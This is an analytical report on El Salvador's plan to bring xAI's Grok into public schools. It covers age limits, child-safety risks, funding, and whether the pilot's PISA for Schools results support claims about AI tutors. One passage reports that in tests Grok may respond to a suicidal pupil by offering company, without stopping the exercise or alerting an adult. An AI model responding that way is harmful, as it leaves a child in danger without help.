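xAI's terms of service require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until they turn 18. The agreement with El Salvador promises Grok to "every student", and the country's public schools start with kindergarten. A first-grader is about seven. If tutoring starts in first grade, most pupils in the first six grades will be younger than xAI's own limit.

xAI wrote this rule and could write a different one for a school edition. It would have good reason to, because the current terms warn that the service may include "sexual situations, or violence", hardly suitable for a seven-year-old learning to read. No separate terms for Salvadoran schools seem to be public. Nor did Common Sense Media use test accounts for children under 13, so its results do not show how Grok treats the younger half of the school population.

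### What would carry over to a school tutor

If xAI removes image generation from the school edition, pupils cannot use the tutor to make sexual pictures of their classmates. Removing the companions would also remove the erotic characters, clothing rewards and relationship levels. xAI would need to remove these features completely, because the case of Good Rudi suggests that a children's character does not stay separate from adult characters in the same product.

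Conversation is harder to make safe because a tutor has to let pupils write freely. Suppose a 14-year-old working on fractions types that nobody would notice if she were gone. The tutor should stop the exercise, take her seriously and alert an adult at the school. Grok's replies in the tests suggest that it might offer to keep her company instead. Even a good reply is not enough if nobody receives the alert, which could easily happen in a small rural school or when a pupil uses the tutor at home in the evening. Alerts also require software or staff to monitor what children write, and neither xAI nor the government has explained who will hold that data.

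Emotional dependence would probably be a smaller problem without companions, but it could still occur. The agreement promises a tutor that adapts to each pupil's preferences. A lonely child might confide in a patient tutor that is always available, even if it has no face or name. The ministry could limit session length and have the tutor start a new conversation for each lesson. Both measures should also reduce the risk of replies getting worse over a long chat, as they did with Good Rudi.

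Age checks should be easier in a school than on the open internet, since the school already knows its pupils' ages and can create their accounts. But these checks protect pupils only inside the school edition. A child could still open the public Grok website on the same tablet unless the school blocks it, and the school can't block it on a phone at home. Pupils who use Grok in class every day may also assume that the public version is safe.

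### Criticism of the school plan

Few people seem to have objected to the Salvadoran agreement specifically on child-safety grounds, partly because the image scandal and the Common Sense Media assessment both came after the announcement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* reported that critics had raised questions about safety and oversight, without naming them. The early objections from The Guardian and AFP focused on antisemitism.

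The named critics were talking about Grok in general, and none of them appears to have commented on El Salvador. They include Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Steve Padilla, a California state senator who helped write the state's law on AI chatbots and told TechCrunch that the assessment confirmed his suspicions. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, accused the companies of promoting Grok and X as safe while failing to prevent abuse. The critics' evidence gives the ministry good reason to keep the ordinary Grok app away from pupils, but they did not test or judge a school edition.

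Neither xAI nor the Salvadoran government appears to have answered the child-safety concerns about the schools. In its public replies, xAI has addressed illegal images and the people who make them, but not how Grok should talk to a child in trouble.

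## What has happened in the schools

By September 2026, more than 1,000 Salvadoran public schools had joined an education reform that includes AI tutors. The reform began before the agreement with xAI, and it is unclear how much of it depends on Grok. Bukele says that pupils in the pilot schools perform as well as those in Germany and Sweden. Their scores on an international test support this claim, but the test cannot show whether AI tutors were responsible.

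### From ten schools to a thousand

The reform began in ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). It combines ordinary lessons with AI tutors on a digital platform. Schools also receive equipment, new teaching materials and staff training. The government extended the reform to 171 schools for a pilot that Bukele said lasted a little over a year. On 5 September 2026 he said the reform had reached more than 1,000 schools, and Estrategia & Negocios still put the number at 1,000 in mid-October.

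That is about a fifth of the public schools. To reach the rest by March 2028, as Bukele has promised, the government must add more than 200 schools a month. The later schools will probably be harder to add, because the government started with those that already had a usable building and an internet connection. Bukele called the first 171 schools a "proof of concept" and warned that a larger programme might not repeat their results, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools*.

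The number of schools in the reform is also a poor measure of how much children use the tutor, because a school can join and use it every day or hardly at all. The government does not seem to have published how many pupils use the tutor or for how many hours a week.

Most of the known money comes from development banks. On 31 March 2026, the World Bank (2026) approved a loan of $501 million for grades 2 to 11, which it will pay out as the government shows progress in learning, in the use of technology and in running the school system. The full programme will cost about $1.07 billion, according to Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in a database of development projects. Dinero's *Funding advances to modernize school infrastructure and technology* reported that CAF, a Latin American development bank, is to lend up to $100 million more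 for school buildings, tablets, computers and some AI tools for teachers. If xAI is providing Grok for free, it is covering a small part of the total cost.

The lenders' plans are slower and smaller than Bukele's. The World Bank programme runs until 2031, three years past his deadline. Estrategia & Negocios put the reform's target at about 500,000 pupils, while the agreement with xAI promises Grok to more than a million.

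### Grok's share

Musk shared the post about Jen Kha's interview on 30 August 2026 with the comment "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador". Bukele replied that there would be great news, and six days later he published the pilot's test results. Anyone who followed the exchange would have concluded that the pupils in the pilot had learned with Grok.

The best evidence that Grok plays some part is an El Salvador in English article, *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*. It reports that the government is developing its AI tools with Grok and two education companies, Kira Learning from the United States and I Hate Flying Bugs from South Korea. It does not specify what each one supplies. Grok might be the tutor that pupils talk to, a model running behind another company's lessons, or a product still in preparation. The World Bank's announcement of its loan mentions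 AI only in general terms and names no supplier.

Grok probably did not teach these pupils for the whole pilot. If the pilot had run for just over a year by September 2026, it began around the middle of 2025, several months before the agreement of 11 December. The AI may have arrived later than the rest of the reform. *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration* (Galdamez, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the education minister, Karla Trigueros, told lawmakers that her ministry would bring AI into public classrooms from 2026. She may have meant only the wider school system, but if she also meant the pilot, the pupils who took the test in June had used an AI tutor for less than half a year.

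It remains unclear which tutor the tested pupils used, which grades used it, and when they started. Musk's post may be accurate, since some classrooms could be using Grok, but nothing published so far links Grok to the test results.

### What the test found

The pilot schools took a test related to PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs PISA and gives it to a representative sample of pupils in each country. The OECD's *PISA for Schools* describes the related test as a tool to help school leaders assess their own pupils and compare their school's results internationally.

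In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from the 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools. (Diario La Página's *Banco Mundial resalta avances educativos de El Salvador* (2026) dates the test to July.) The World Bank said their results were comparable with the Swedish and German averages in PISA 2022. Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026) reports that the Bank called this surprising and very encouraging, but noted that the results did not describe the whole school system. Miriam Preckler, CAF's director of education, said the pupils had done better than Germany in some areas.

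The scores do not appear to be public. Without them, "comparable" could mean 5 points below Germany or 25, and outsiders cannot check which subjects were strongest. Both banks are lending money for the Salvadoran reforms, so they have an interest in good results. The OECD, which has no such loans, should publish the scores if the government agrees.

An average of seven pupils per school took the test. That is too few to judge any one school, which is the usual purpose of PISA for Schools, but enough for an average of the whole group. With 1,198 pupils, chance would typically move the average by less than 10 points either way. How the schools chose the pupils matters much more. Bitcoin News, a weak source on education, described them as volunteers. If that is right, keen and confident pupils were probably more likely to take part.

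### The size of the gap

Three days after Bukele's announcement, the OECD published the national results of PISA 2025. The table compares El Salvador's scores, from the OECD's *Executive Summary*, with the 2022 averages that the pilot schools are supposed to have matched. The German and Swedish averages are each country's 2025 score minus its change since 2022, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

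| Subject | El Salvador, 2025 | Germany, 2022 | Sweden, 2022 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 385 | 493 | 493 | 108 |
| Reading | 366 | 480 | 487 | 114–121 |
| Mathematics | 346 | 475 | 482 | 129–136 |

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that 15-year-olds gain about 20 points in a year of school, which would make the smallest of these gaps worth more than five years. The OECD warns against applying that rule mechanically to differences between countries, but even a rough conversion shows how much the pilot schools would have had to improve. Between 2022 and 2025, the largest national rise in science was Uzbekistan's 83 points, and the next largest was Georgia's 38. A group of 171 schools can improve faster than a whole country, but a rise of more than 100 points in about a year would still be extraordinary.

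*171 escuelas públicas de El Salvador alcanzan en un año niveles educativos* (Gómez Villegas, 2026) reported that the schools had reached Swedish and German levels in one year. The pupils may have improved less than this suggests, because the claim assumes that the schools started well below those levels. No test of the same schools from before the reform seems to be public, nor any result for similar schools outside it, so the June scores show how the pupils performed at the end of the pilot but not how much they learned during it.

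Bukele has said that the government picked schools with basic infrastructure, an internet connection and a community willing to take part (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). Such schools probably did better than average from the start. But better-off neighbourhoods alone would not explain the result, since the OECD puts the difference in science between El Salvador's most and least advantaged pupils at 73 points, well short of 108.

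The choice of pupils could have had as large an effect. If a school with 20 pupils of the right age entered only its best seven, its average would rise by roughly 60 points, assuming a typical spread of scores, without any better teaching. There is no evidence that schools did this. But the government should publish how it chose the 1,198 pupils, because a favourable selection of both schools and pupils could account for most of the gap.

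### The national results

El Salvador's PISA scores rose by 12 points in science, 3 in mathematics and 2 in reading between 2022 and 2025. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, counts the country among those that improved in science, when many others were stagnating or declining. The rises in mathematics and reading are small enough to be due to chance. El Salvador ranked 73rd in science, 72nd in reading and 82nd in mathematics, out of about 90 countries and regions. About 61 percent of its pupils fell below the basic level in all three subjects.

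*El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results*, published by El Salvador in English, reports that Trigueros partly credited the government's reforms, including digital devices and AI, for the progress. (The article appears to swap the mathematics and science scores.) AI can have contributed very little, because the pilot covered about 3 percent of public schools. Even if every pilot school had gained 100 points, the national average would have risen by only about 3. Grok is an even less likely cause, because the agreement with xAI came at the end of the year in which pupils took the test.

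### Other changes in the pilot schools

Bukele has conceded most of this. In a series of posts on 7 September, two days after the headlines about Germany and Sweden, he wrote that the government had never presented the pilot's results as a national average, that the 171 schools were not a representative sample, and that the tutors did not deserve all the credit. The schools had also received better connections, equipment and teacher training.

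Bukele also pointed to a rise in teacher attendance, which has little to do with AI tutoring. Attendance in the pilot schools rose from 76 to 97 percent, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador's AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising* (2026). The reform required teachers to log in and out of the platform, which presumably made absences easier to see. Bukele argued that if the programme brings teachers to school and pupils learn more as a result, it deserves credit for the improvement.

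He is right about the programme as a whole, because a government deciding whether to extend the entire package needs to know what the package achieves. But the argument does not support xAI's case, since a school can record attendance without a language model. Attendance would also explain little of the gap. Pupils had about 28 percent more teaching than before, which by the OECD's rule of thumb would add 5 or 6 points over a year.

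### A trial that would isolate the tutor

Bukele has acknowledged that isolating the tutor's effect would require a different experiment. The expansion makes one fairly cheap to run. The ministry could take 300 schools that already have the connections, tablets, training and attendance rules, and randomly choose half to switch on the AI tutor. The other half would use the same platform and exercises without it for one school year.

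The ministry should draw lots among schools, not pupils, because classmates share teachers and tablets. Every pupil in the chosen grades would sit an exam without AI at the start and end of the year. Because the lottery makes the two groups alike on average, any difference in their progress would come from the tutor. With about 20 pupils tested in each school, such a trial could reliably detect an effect of about 15 PISA points, which is less than a year of learning. To compare Grok with a competitor, the ministry would need a third group of schools using another company's tutor.

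The schools without the tutor would lose little, because most schools are waiting for it anyway. All the country's schools are to take part in the PISA programme in 2028, according to Periódico Equilibrium's *Todas las escuelas del país participarán en programa PISA en 2028* (2026). But if Bukele keeps to his timetable, every public school will have AI tutors by then, leaving no public schools without them for comparison.

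### Evidence from other countries

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller trial of this kind in Turkey. Nearly a thousand high school pupils practised mathematics with different kinds of help. Some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Others used a version with instructions from teachers, which gave hints but not the answer. A third group had only their books and notes.

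Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice exercises than those with books, and pupils with the guarded version scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without chatbots, pupils who had used the plain version did 17 percent worse than those who had never had a chatbot, probably because they had let it do the work. The guardrails prevented this harm, but pupils who had used the guarded version did only about as well as those with books. Results in El Salvador may differ, because today's models are far more capable and a year of tutoring might achieve more than a few sessions. Still, the experiment shows that high marks on the platform itself would be poor evidence of learning.

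Teachers in rural Colombia described a similar problem to the news site Rest of World in 2025. They said pupils were copying answers from Meta's chatbot, which is built into apps such as WhatsApp, and then failing exams. These anecdotes are about a general chatbot that no school had chosen, but they are relevant to El Salvador because pupils there may have access to the public version of Grok at home.

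Peru is a closer comparison. An AI mathematics tutor and a career coach have reached about 4,500 pupils in 85 schools in Lima, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). That figure does not measure what the pupils learned.

Pupils in PISA 2025 also answered questions about AI. Those who did not use it for specific schoolwork tasks scored higher than those who did. Weaker pupils may ask for more help, so this does not prove that AI held anyone back, but it also does not support the idea that access to a chatbot is enough to improve learning.

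### Criticism in El Salvador

Some Salvadoran critics began with the national test scores. *Qué consideraciones debemos estimar de los resultados de la prueba PISA* (2026), an opinion piece in Diario Co Latino, called the PISA 2025 results disastrous. That description fits the level of the scores but omits the improvement in science.

On 18 September, Bukele wrote, referring to AI in public schools, that El Salvador would surprise the world again in a few years. Leonel Herrera, a columnist for Diario Co Latino, replied in *Economía e IA* (2026) that most people were waiting for help with the cost of living. He cited a consumer foundation's estimate that 41.7 percent of Salvadorans have trouble feeding themselves for lack of money. He also criticized Bukele's silence about nearly 200,000 Salvadorans in the United States losing their temporary protection from deportation.

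The government responds that education is itself a way out of poverty. When the World Bank approved its loan, the finance minister, Jerson Posada, called the programme a direct investment in the next generation's ability to find work. The government has also announced education spending of more than $3 billion a year, over 8 percent of the country's economic output. Bukele stresses that the pupils in the pilot were ordinary children from public schools, not elite private ones, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026).

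If a poor child can reach the German average within a year or two, few other uses of public money would do as much good. But Herrera's objection is strongest while nobody knows whether the tutors work, because Salvadorans will have to repay the loans either way. Bukele has said that national assessments will show whether the pilot's gains are spreading, and that if they are not, the authorities will look for the reasons and make adjustments.
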